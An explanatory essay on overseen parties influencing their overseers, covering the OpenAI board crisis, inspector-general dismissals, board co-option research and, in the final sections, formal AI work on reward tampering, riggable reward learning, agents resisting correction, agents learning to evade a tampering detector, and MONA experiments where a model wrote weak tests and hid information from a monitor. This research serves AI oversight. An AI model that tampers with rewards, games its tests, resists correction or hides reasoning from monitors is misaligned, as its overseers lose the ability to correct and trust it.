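ICML kept a bidding period for 2026. Its organisers didn't mention randomised assignment when they announced that year's changes, though ICML may still use it. They stressed penalties instead. If a paper involves collusion, ICML may reject every submission by any of its authors. NeurIPS (2026) likewise threatens to reject all of a colluder's papers and notify their home institution. Such penalties could deter people who have much to lose, but only if they expect the organisers to catch them.

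## Removal of overseers: OpenAI's board and the US inspectors general

Chief executives and presidents can sometimes remove the people who check them, even where a charter or statute makes this harder, whereas an author at a computer science conference can't have a harsh reviewer dismissed. Most of the OpenAI directors who used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive in 2023 lost their own seats within days. A statute should have slowed the dismissal of the inspectors general of US government departments, but the President dismissed them without following it.

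### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit with a mission to build AI that helps humanity. It grew into a large business, but the nonprofit's board still controlled it and had to serve the original mission, as Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* explains. The directors chose their own successors. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft had no board seat even though it had committed about $13 billion. On paper, neither the chief executive, Sam Altman, nor the investors could remove the directors who oversaw him.

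On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman and took him off the board. They also removed its chairman, Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Their statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (Fortune, 2023). It gave no examples. The complaint was about oversight itself, since a board can't check conduct it doesn't know about.

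Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in 2024 that Altman had tried to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper he disliked. If she is right, the dispute over who would oversee Altman began before the directors dismissed him.

Brockman quit in protest the same day. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, she championed the effort to bring Altman back. Two days later the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too.

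On 21 November, Altman agreed to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman didn't get their seats back at that point.

### A power the board could not use

Nobody disputed that the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned the decision. But to make the dismissal last, the directors needed someone willing to run the company, staff willing to work there and an investor willing to keep supplying money and computers. All of them could refuse without breaking any rule. If nine in ten employees had left for Microsoft, the directors would still have controlled the company, but with only a tenth of its staff.

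The directors' removal is a case of selection influence, although Altman's part in it is hard to separate from his supporters'. Staff demanded the board's resignation, and Altman's return depended on a change of directors. The outgoing directors also gained from the settlement, which kept Altman off the new board and led to an outside review of what had happened.

The staff and investors may also have been correcting a bad decision. The board had explained itself poorly and hadn't consulted OpenAI's largest investors. Its members answered to no voters or shareholders, so a revolt was nearly the only check on them. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissal was justified without knowing the board's reasons in detail. But most employees had no way to judge whether Altman had misled the board either, and their threat would have been just as effective if he had.

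### The law firm's review

A committee of Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale to investigate, according to OpenAI (2023). Both men had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so his return had helped determine who picked his investigators. A finding against him could also have set off a second revolt. This doesn't show that WilmerHale slanted its work.

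WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. When the review ended in March 2024, OpenAI announced that the board had "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman and that Altman was rejoining the board. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal. It also found that the old board had acted in good faith and within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor said the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety, the company's finances or its statements to customers and business partners, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

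The review found that Altman's conduct didn't oblige the board to dismiss him, but a board can have good reason to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. The review accepted that the directors were entitled to make that choice and mainly criticised how they carried it out. They hadn't foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise the company, and they hadn't let Altman answer their concerns first, according to Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the evidence supported these conclusions.

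### Chief executives who bargain over their boards

Economists had modelled a slower version of this contest 25 years earlier. In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach asked why boards that are supposed to supervise chief executives often end up friendly to them. In their model, nobody knows at first how able the chief executive is, and the company's results give the first indication. The board and the chief executive then bargain over pay and who will fill vacant board seats. After that, the directors decide whether to investigate further, which they find unpleasant, and whether to keep or replace the chief executive. More independent directors find monitoring less unpleasant, so they do more of it.

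Good results weaken oversight by giving a board less reason to investigate its chief executive. Suppose a board expects its chief executive to earn the company $10 million more than a replacement would, and an investigation would raise or lower that estimate by $20 million with equal probability. If the estimate rises to $30 million, the board keeps the chief executive. If it falls to minus $10 million, the board hires the replacement and avoids the loss. The average gain over hiring the replacement is $15 million with the investigation and $10 million without it, so the board should be willing to spend up to $5 million on the investigation. If the first estimate were $25 million, the investigation would change it to $45 million or $5 million. The board would keep the chief executive either way, so it would gain nothing by investigating.

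The second chief executive can also bargain harder, because losing them would cost the company $25 million. Chief executives want to keep their jobs, so they use some of this bargaining power to get directors who will monitor them less. Hermalin and Weisbach's model therefore predicts that boards become less independent the longer a successful chief executive stays, and that companies add independent directors after bad results.

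This makes friendly boards harder to interpret. A board may be weak because its chief executive has done well, in which case shareholders got good performance in exchange for weaker oversight. But the estimate of the chief executive's ability can become outdated, and a board that has stopped investigating will be slow to notice.

OpenAI fits the bargaining part of the model well. The staff's threat to leave made Altman extremely hard to replace, whatever his abilities, and the board got new directors when he returned. But while the directors in the model know how strong the chief executive's position is and bargain accordingly, OpenAI's directors apparently didn't know until they had dismissed him.

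### Who picks the directors

In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (1999), Anil Shivdasani and David Yermack compared large US companies where the chief executive helped choose directors with companies where a committee of other directors chose them. They counted chief executives as involved if they sat on the nominating committee or if the company had no such committee. Companies with involved chief executives appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" ones, outsiders with a conflict of interest such as a business tie to the company.

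Share prices also reacted less favourably to a new independent director when the chief executive had been involved in the selection. Investors seem to have doubted that these directors would be as independent as their formal status suggested. All the directors in this price comparison counted as independent, which makes it harder to attribute all the findings to how directors were classified. The findings still can't prove that the chief executive's involvement caused the weaker appointments, since a company with a dominant chief executive might have chosen the same people without giving the chief executive a formal role.

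*Co-opted Boards*, by Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen (2014), defines co-option as the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. This can be measured without knowing who sat on which committee. Chief executives usually have some say over such appointments, and the new directors may feel loyal to the chief executive they joined under.

Their second measure counts independent directors who joined the board before the chief executive took office. For example, a board might have ten directors, eight of them independent. If six of the ten joined after the chief executive took office, co-option is 60%. If five of those six are independent, the board is 80% independent by the usual measure, but only 30% of its directors are independent and couldn't have been chosen with the chief executive's help.

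Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive when results are poor. Coles and colleagues found that this link weakened as the share of co-opted directors rose. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also earned more, although their pay was not more closely tied to performance, and their companies invested more. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive took office was a better predictor of how well a board monitored than the usual share of independent directors.

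Hermalin and Weisbach's model suggests a rival explanation. A chief executive who has proved able will stay long enough to see many directors replaced, and will also deserve more patience after one bad year. Coles and colleagues adjusted for time in office, which deals with part of this problem but doesn't fully account for reputation. The higher pay fits either explanation. Their results still undermine the use of formal independence as a test of whether a board can resist its chief executive. Studies of audit committees, which must also consist of independent directors, suggest the same.

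### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, separates the choice of directors from most other decisions. Its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to elect a majority of the board, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, through a single share held by a company they own. They keep that vote even if they give away most of their equity, as they have pledged to do, and lose it only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

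Under this arrangement, the founders who run Anthropic can outvote all its other shareholders but can't elect most of the directors who supervise them. At an ordinary company, a chief executive with a majority of the votes could replace the whole board. The trust also makes the board accountable to a body outside it that can replace directors who do badly, which OpenAI's old structure lacked.

The trust's powers have no end date but can be amended, so the protection depends on the rules for amending them. When Anthropic first described the trust in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and the founders' share counts in such a vote, no supermajority can form without the founders, so they could block changes but not make them alone.

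The trust also can't prevent what happened at OpenAI. Staff loyal to a founder can threaten to leave no matter how the company elects its directors, and directors the trust chose would face the same choice between backing down and losing the workforce.

### Thirty days' notice

Inspectors general work inside US government agencies, where their offices audit programmes and investigate fraud and misconduct. Before the Inspector General Act of 1978, agencies' own managers typically controlled this work. The Senate committee that reported on the bill called that an "inherent conflict of interest". The act made inspectors general report to both the head of their agency and Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026).

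There are now 70 such posts. In 33 cabinet departments and larger agencies, the President appoints the inspector general, subject to Senate confirmation. In 30 smaller bodies, the head of the agency appoints the inspector general and can remove them, so the conflict that the committee described partly survives there. In the larger agencies, the President can remove the inspector general but also appoints the officials whom the inspector general investigates.

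Congress has made removing an inspector general slower and more public, but it has never required the President to have a particular reason. Since 2008 the President has had to tell both houses of Congress at least 30 days in advance. In his first term, President Trump gave little more than a loss of confidence as his reason for dismissing inspectors general, as Law & Crime recounts, so in 2022 Congress began to require a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons".

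The 2022 law also closed off some ways around the notice period. The President can't put an inspector general on leave during the 30 days without finding that the person threatens employees or the government's interests. After a removal, the acting inspector general must report to Congress within 15 days on the work in progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025). These rules give Congress a chance to ask whether a removal would disrupt an investigation, but they don't let Congress stop the removal.

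For decades, custom did more than the law to protect inspectors general. President Reagan removed all 15 on his first day in office in 1981. Members of both parties objected, and he renominated five. Representative L. H. Fountain, who chaired the House committee responsible, said the worst damage came from the perception that inspectors general were political appointees who would leave with each administration. Later presidents left inspectors general in place on taking office, until 2025.

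### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. They learned of it from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to buildings, devices and networks, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The President had not given Congress notice or reasons. Eight of the inspectors general sued in February, asking to return to work.

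Government lawyers argued that the law let the President remove inspectors general without preconditions. They said the sentence about notifying Congress has "no grammatical connection" to the sentence that authorises removal, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. On this reading, a President who gives no notice breaks a duty to Congress, but the removal still takes effect.

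Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025 that the President had obviously violated the act, but she refused to reinstate anyone. A court will normally order this kind of remedy only if the plaintiffs would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. Reyes reasoned that if the President had followed the act, the eight would have worked for another 30 days and then lost their jobs. If she reinstated them, he could notify Congress and remove them again a month later. She called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach", according to Government Executive (2025), and postponed the question of back pay.

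The reasoning shows a weakness in protecting overseers with a notice period. Congress wanted the 30 days so that it could react before an investigation lost its leader, but the court treated the loss as a month's work for the inspectors general, which is small and easy to put a price on. Their lawyers had argued that the dismissals would also harm the public by encouraging wrongdoing, but this didn't persuade Reyes to grant the order. By then the President had nominated successors for four of the eight posts, and a notice rule gives overseers little protection if a court enforces it only after their successors have been nominated.

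### The Supreme Court on removal

Reyes put the rest of the case on hold to wait for *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the President's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection and competition regulator. The law allowed him to dismiss FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that this limit was unconstitutional (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had let Congress protect the heads of independent commissions from dismissal without cause.

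The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so the President must be able to remove anyone who exercises that power. But on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld similar protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". The dissenting justices in *Slaughter* asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should be exempt.

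Neither ruling settles how far Congress may protect inspectors general from removal. A notice rule restricts the President much less than the FTC's rule did, because it allows removal for any reason after a month's wait. The *Slaughter* majority described executive power mainly through actions against private parties, such as issuing regulations and bringing lawsuits. Inspectors general chiefly examine the government itself, though some of their offices can make arrests and carry out searches. The Court also left open how far Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official, and lawyers disagree about whether inspectors general are inferior officers. Inspectors general would struggle to claim the Federal Reserve's exception, since most of their offices date from 1978 or later.

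The case brought by the eight inspectors general resumed after *Slaughter*. In July 2026, Reyes told both sides to prepare requests for a final judgment without a trial.

A later ruling concerns lower-ranking officials. In July 2025 the government fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York for nearly ten years, in an email that cited the President's constitutional powers. *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026) explains that civil service law allows the government to dismiss such employees only for reasons that promote "the efficiency of the service", and only after notice and a chance to respond. Judge Jesse Furman rejected the government's claim that these limits usurp presidential power (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). If higher courts agree, career auditors and investigators will keep more protection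 than the inspectors general they work for.

### Who replaced them

A President gains less from dismissing an overseer if someone else picks the successor, so the 2022 law also limits the President's choice of replacement. When a post falls vacant, the inspector general's senior deputy normally takes over. The President may choose someone else, but only from senior staff already working in inspectors general's offices, and must again give Congress notice and reasons.

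This limit has worked better than the notice rule for removals. *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, an essay in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, found that the administration had apparently followed the limit every time the President chose an acting inspector general. His letters to Congress still denied that the law could bind him. The President had removed about 20 inspectors general and won Senate confirmation for eight replacements. Career officials ran most of the remaining offices.

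The essay describes the eight as unusually close to the President or to the heads of their agencies. One of them, T. March Bell at the health department, described the job as investigating "to support the initiatives of President Trump". Platte Moring, the new inspector general at the Defense Department, froze a staff proposal to evaluate military strikes on boats suspected of smuggling drugs, because he wanted to consult the department's leaders first. Before Moring was confirmed, a career official in an acting role completed a report very critical of the defense secretary. *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* reports that several new appointees have turned their attention from federal agencies to alleged fraud in the states.

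Other cases don't fit this pattern. Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman whom the President appointed at the Labor Department, aggressively investigated the President's labor secretary. The essay has no explanation for why the White House allowed it. The career official at the Defense Department had been acting on a request from senators of both parties, so the contrast with Moring may be due as much to support from Congress as to who appointed whom.

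Oversight has decreased as well as changed direction. *Oversight diminished* (2026), by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, found that inspectors general in cabinet departments were completing fewer audits and investigations. *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that their offices had lost an average of 19% of their staff since the end of 2024. The dismissals are not the only cause, because the administration was cutting staff across the government. Smaller budgets and hiring limits would weaken even an inspector general whom nobody could dismiss, and the threat of more cuts gives those still in office a reason to be careful.

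### The case for letting presidents remove overseers

Eric Soskin, one of the dismissed inspectors general, defended the President's right to dismiss him. He had been the Transportation Department's inspector general since Trump's first term. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (Soskin, 2025), filed in the eight plaintiffs' case, argues that voters elect nobody in the executive branch except the President, who has to act through other officials. In Soskin's view, voters can fairly blame the President for what those officials do only if the President can remove them. An inspector general decides whom to investigate and can damage careers, so one whom no elected person could remove would hold power that voters couldn't control.

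Soskin also thinks that answering directly to the President strengthens inspectors general in dealing with everyone else, because they can say "no" to a cabinet secretary when an ordinary employee under the secretary's supervision might not dare. He thinks their independence depends on presidents' long habit of leaving them in office, and that inspectors general would endanger this habit by appearing to favour one administration's policies. The White House put the charge of partisanship more harshly, calling the people it dismissed "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

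Real cases support the argument, because overseers can also behave badly. President Biden removed the Railroad Retirement Board's inspector general in 2024 during a misconduct investigation. That same year, other inspectors general recommended that he consider removing Joseph Cuffari of the Department of Homeland Security for misconduct. Cuffari stayed, and in 2026 he told Congress that the department's secretary had "systematically obstructed" his office's work. By contrast, no one had the legal power to replace the directors on OpenAI's old board, so when they made a decision that most of the company opposed, staff had no formal way to challenge it and threatened to leave.

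Soskin's argument is weakest where the official who can dismiss the overseer is also under investigation. Voters can hold a President responsible only for what they know about, and they learn some of it from inspectors general's reports. A President who dismisses an inspector general before a damaging report appears makes the overseer answer to someone the voters elected, but leaves voters knowing less about the President.

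The power to remove an overseer can belong to someone other than the party it checks. Inspectors general already have a council with a committee that investigates complaints against them. That committee could in principle decide which removals are justified, but Soskin objected to giving such committees more power because they would answer to no elected official. The President can also influence the council. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the administration put a hold on the council's funding in 2025, and that GAO found flaws in how the system handles oversight of inspectors general. In early 2026 the council's members elected one of the President's new appointees as their leader.

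Congress has few ways left to make removal itself harder. The Supreme Court ruled in 1926 that Congress couldn't require the Senate's consent before a President removed a postmaster, and *Slaughter* casts doubt on most rules that require a good reason for removal. Congress can still discourage removals politically, by holding hearings or refusing to confirm replacements. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Congress's Anti-Removal Power in Action* points out that these tools work only if members are willing to face political backlash for using them. The Senate confirmed eight of the President's replacements.

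Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* considers the larger change of putting inspectors general under Congress, like GAO, so that the President could no longer dismiss them. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give executive powers to an official whom Congress itself can remove. Inspectors general who worked for Congress would therefore probably have to give up making arrests, though they could still audit agencies and publish their findings. Agencies that disliked their questions might also be slower to hand over records.

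## Formal models of an AI agent that can influence its source of feedback

An AI agent that learns its goals from people's feedback can change both who judges it and what its goals are by choosing whom to ask. If one person would set it an easy goal and another a hard one, the agent can score well by asking the first. By contrast, a President who dismisses an inspector general changes who judges his conduct but not what he wants.

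Most research on this problem concerns reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by giving it numerical rewards and adjusting it to earn more. The reward function is the rule that turns events into rewards. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so designers often have the agent learn one from people's answers, ratings or corrections. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that pursue their reward function while still learning it, which gives them a reason to influence what they learn.

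### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

A history, h, is the complete record of what the agent did and observed. An environment, μ, is one way the world might be, including what each person would answer if asked. Each candidate goal is a reward function, R, which gives every history a score. A learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each candidate goal once the history is complete, written P(R | h). The agent chooses a policy, π, which is a rule for picking actions, to maximise

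V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) × (Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h)).

This formula weights each goal's score, R(h), by P(R | h), the probability that the agent will end up with that goal. The agent's actions affect the score, as they should, but they may also affect the probability, and so which goal the agent ends up with.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't shift the process's conclusion on average. Formally, the average reward function, Σₕ P(h | π) × (Σ_R P(R | h) × R), must be the same for every policy, from any point in the history onwards. With two candidate goals, this means the agent's expected probability of ending up with each one doesn't depend on what it does. If some policy can change the average, the process is riggable.

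An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The environment alone must determine how likely each goal is, through some P(R | μ) that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the probabilities an agent might hold after seeing the evidence must average to the probability it held before.

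An unriggable process can still be influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss deciding whether it plays white or black. Normally it earns a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can choose to earn the reward if its opponent wins instead. The chance that it will want white to win is 50% whether or not it makes this switch, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

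They also proved a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process that has the same average reward function after every history and leads to the same behaviour, if one may enlarge the set of possible environments. This applies to the chess player too, so a process can be uninfluenceable in the formal sense and still give the agent a goal nobody intended.

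### Choosing between two overseers

Suppose an agent must find out whether to pursue goal A or goal B, and treats the answer of whichever overseer it asks as final. Overseer M endorses A with probability 0.9, and overseer F with probability 0.2. The agent can earn 10 if its goal is A but only 3 if its goal is B. It expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3 from asking M, and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 from asking F. It therefore asks M regardless of which goal people want it to pursue, even if both overseers are honest.

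A process can be uninfluenceable only if the answers are about some fact. Suppose people want A with probability 0.2, and F always reports correctly what they want. M says A whenever people want A, but also says A seven times out of eight when they want B. M then says A with probability 0.9 and F says A with probability 0.2, as before.

The probability that people want A rises only from 20% to 22% if M says A, and falls to zero if M says B. M says A 90% of the time, so the average is still 20%. F's answer moves the probability to either 100% or zero, and the average is again 20%. So the agent can no longer make A more likely to be its goal by asking M.

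The answers can still help the agent choose a plan. Suppose that pursuing A earns 10 if people want A and nothing otherwise, while pursuing B earns 3 if they want B and nothing otherwise. Even after M endorses A, pursuing B is worth slightly more (2.3 compared with 2.2), so the agent would pursue B whatever M said, and asking M is worth no more than asking nobody.

| | Ask M | Ask F |
|---|---|---|
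| What the riggable agent expects to earn | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| What it earns, judged by what people want | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| What the uninfluenceable agent expects to earn | 2.4 | 4.4 |

The uninfluenceable agent still chooses its overseer, but it chooses F because F is better informed, and it would ask M if M were the reliable one. Getting a better-informed overseer is the good reason for letting an overseen party choose, as when a company moves to an audit office that understands its industry. But the agent has to know how reliable each overseer is. If its designers gave it the wrong figures, it could trust M and be misled.

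### A child asking for career advice

In Armstrong and colleagues' example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, with a reward of 10, or a doctor, with a reward of 1, and accepts the answer as final. If the mother would certainly say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals an answer that was already fixed, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because both parents offer a 50% chance of banker. It is still influenceable, because the choice of parent decides the career whenever the two disagree.

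A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse than another under every candidate goal. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor, and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either goal. The banker's reward function gives 9 for asking the mother and 10 for asking the father, and the doctor's gives 0 and 1, so asking the father is better under both. But a child who asks the mother becomes a banker and is scored as one, getting 9, while a child who asks the father becomes a doctor and gets 1, so the child asks the mother. The mistake is to compare scores under two different goals when the action determines which goal applies.

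Armstrong and colleagues proved that the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way. A riggable process may not lead to such a sacrifice with its existing reward functions, but for every riggable process, some consistent relabelling of those functions would lead to one.

They then trained simple agents on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a penalty of 0.1 per move. They treated the mother's answer as correct. When the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the ordinary agent walked to the mother and back before taking the money, and scored 9.5. It could have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money. It could already predict her answer, but its learning process counted only answers it had received.

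When both parents would say doctor, the agent avoided asking. This left its goal half banker and half doctor, so it took the money and scored 4.9 by its own count but −0.1 by the correct goal. When the parents' answers were independent coin tosses, it asked the father because he was closer. It expected to earn 5.2 but averaged 2.45 by the correct goal.

The remedy they tested makes the goal depend on what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward is written on a note in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the note itself. If they instead specify the reward someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on, the agent can't learn anything about its goal from a note it forged. On the grid, the default policy was to go to the mother. An agent using this remedy went straight to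 the money or the stethoscope when it could predict her answer. When it couldn't and the parents' answers were independent, it asked her. When it couldn't and the parents always agreed, it asked the father, who was closer, and inferred her answer from his.

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but the designers must choose the default policy well and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely in advance. The agent must also be able to predict what would have happened under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious drawback, because designers who may have made mistakes have good reason to modify the process.

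### Judging plans by the current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to find where an agent has a reason to interfere with its own rewards. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. Arrows show what can affect what. An agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward, though lying on such a path doesn't prove that the agent has an incentive to influence it.

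In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can increase its reward in two ways. It can change the state of the world to one that the reward function scores higher, or it can change the reward function itself. Designers want the agent to use only the first.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where an agent should bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area. Its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, but the user corrects it if the agent passes the user's square. Other squares let the agent edit the reward function. An ideal ordinary agent edits it to favour both rocks and diamonds, then collects everything.

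Their first remedy is for the agent to judge all its plans by its current reward function. At time k, it maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future states Sₜ, where Θₖ is its current reward function, instead of the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), which uses the reward function it will have at time t. An agent with goal B would then have no reason to seek out an overseer who would give it the easier goal A, since its later work on A would earn no reward under B.

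The same reasoning can make an agent resist correction. If it foresees that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to keep the old one. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human overrides, argues that an agent therefore has an incentive to modify any human enforcement process that obstructs its goal.

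Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a second version, which plans as if it would go on pursuing its current goal even if someone changed its reward function. It has no incentive to cause or prevent a change, so it gathers diamonds without avoiding the user or editing the reward function. However, it also has no incentive to protect a good reward function from accidents. Designers have to decide whether protecting the reward function matters more than being able to correct it.

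Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can read the reward function, because the agent might then change the function to persuade them that it will cooperate. The remedy also doesn't stop an agent from feeding false information to an unchanged reward function, for example by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the camera image. The reward function would then have to interpret those beliefs correctly.

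They also analysed agents that treat feedback as evidence about a fixed intended goal. An agent that treats feedback this way gains only by making it more informative. This is usually desirable, but the agent might forcefully interrogate someone to learn more about their preferences. It may also ignore a valid correction if its designers gave it a poor model of how feedback relates to what people want. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if its expected result doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Armstrong's group calls this unriggable.

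### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a simpler change to training. The agent learns from approval, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, including its long-term effects. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training adjusts the policy using only the supervisor's answer.

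Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next feedback it gets. If it gets feedback on the action it takes, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so it learns to tamper.

Suppose the agent draws the two actions separately, each time choosing working or tampering with equal probability. Half of all answers then arrive after the agent has tampered, so every question receives an average bonus of 5. On average, questions about working score 6 and questions about tampering score 5. This gap of 1 is the same as it would be without tampering, so the agent learns to work.

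The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the question. An agent that brought in an overseer who rated everything 10 points higher would gain nothing. But an overseer may be lenient about only one kind of conduct. If tampering adds 10 only to questions about tampering, those questions score 5 on average and questions about working score 1, so the agent learns to tamper. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own scores in this way self-aggrandizing, and consider their assumption too strong for many real settings.

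They tested the method in a three-dimensional simulation where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, and an agent can corrupt the feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. The table gives results for two standard training methods, policy gradients and Q-learning.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
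| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the blocks can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the drop in tampering came before decoupling. Agents trained on approval consider only the next answer, so they have no reason to set up future chances to tamper, though they still took chances they came across. Decoupling then cut tampering by roughly half or more. Some of the remaining tampering seems to have been accidental, because the agent in the last row disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes even though it gained nothing by doing so.

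The penalty failed even though its detector had caught every case of tampering by a previously unseen agent. An agent trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and eventually tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The supervisor in these tests was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so its approval was more accurate than a person's would be. People would also have to judge actions the agent never took, whose results they couldn't observe. The averages come from only two training runs per agent, though the differences between runs were mostly small.

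### MONA

In *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) extended short-sighted training to language models. An ordinary agent learns to maximise its present reward plus all the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent learns to maximise only the reward for its present step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be in future. It could still learn a long plan, but only if each step looked good to the overseer.

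MONA is meant to prevent cheating that takes several steps, such as weakening a test now to get an easy pass later. Farquhar and colleagues used a causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control rewards after the present step. It still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's present judgement, so it might gain by replacing its overseer if it could do so before that step was scored.

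In their first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, helped create its own evaluator by writing tests for a programming problem before writing code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but very simple tests, which bad code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on separate, better tests. With MONA, it received a lower measured reward but wrote better code, even though both versions received the same feedback at each step. These results held across ten training runs of each version.

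In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. Nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly in this artificial dataset. The model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary with ordinary training, but not with MONA. A monitoring model didn't detect the hidden information. In a third experiment, on a grid, an ordinary agent learned to block a camera so that it could score twice, while a MONA agent scored once as intended.

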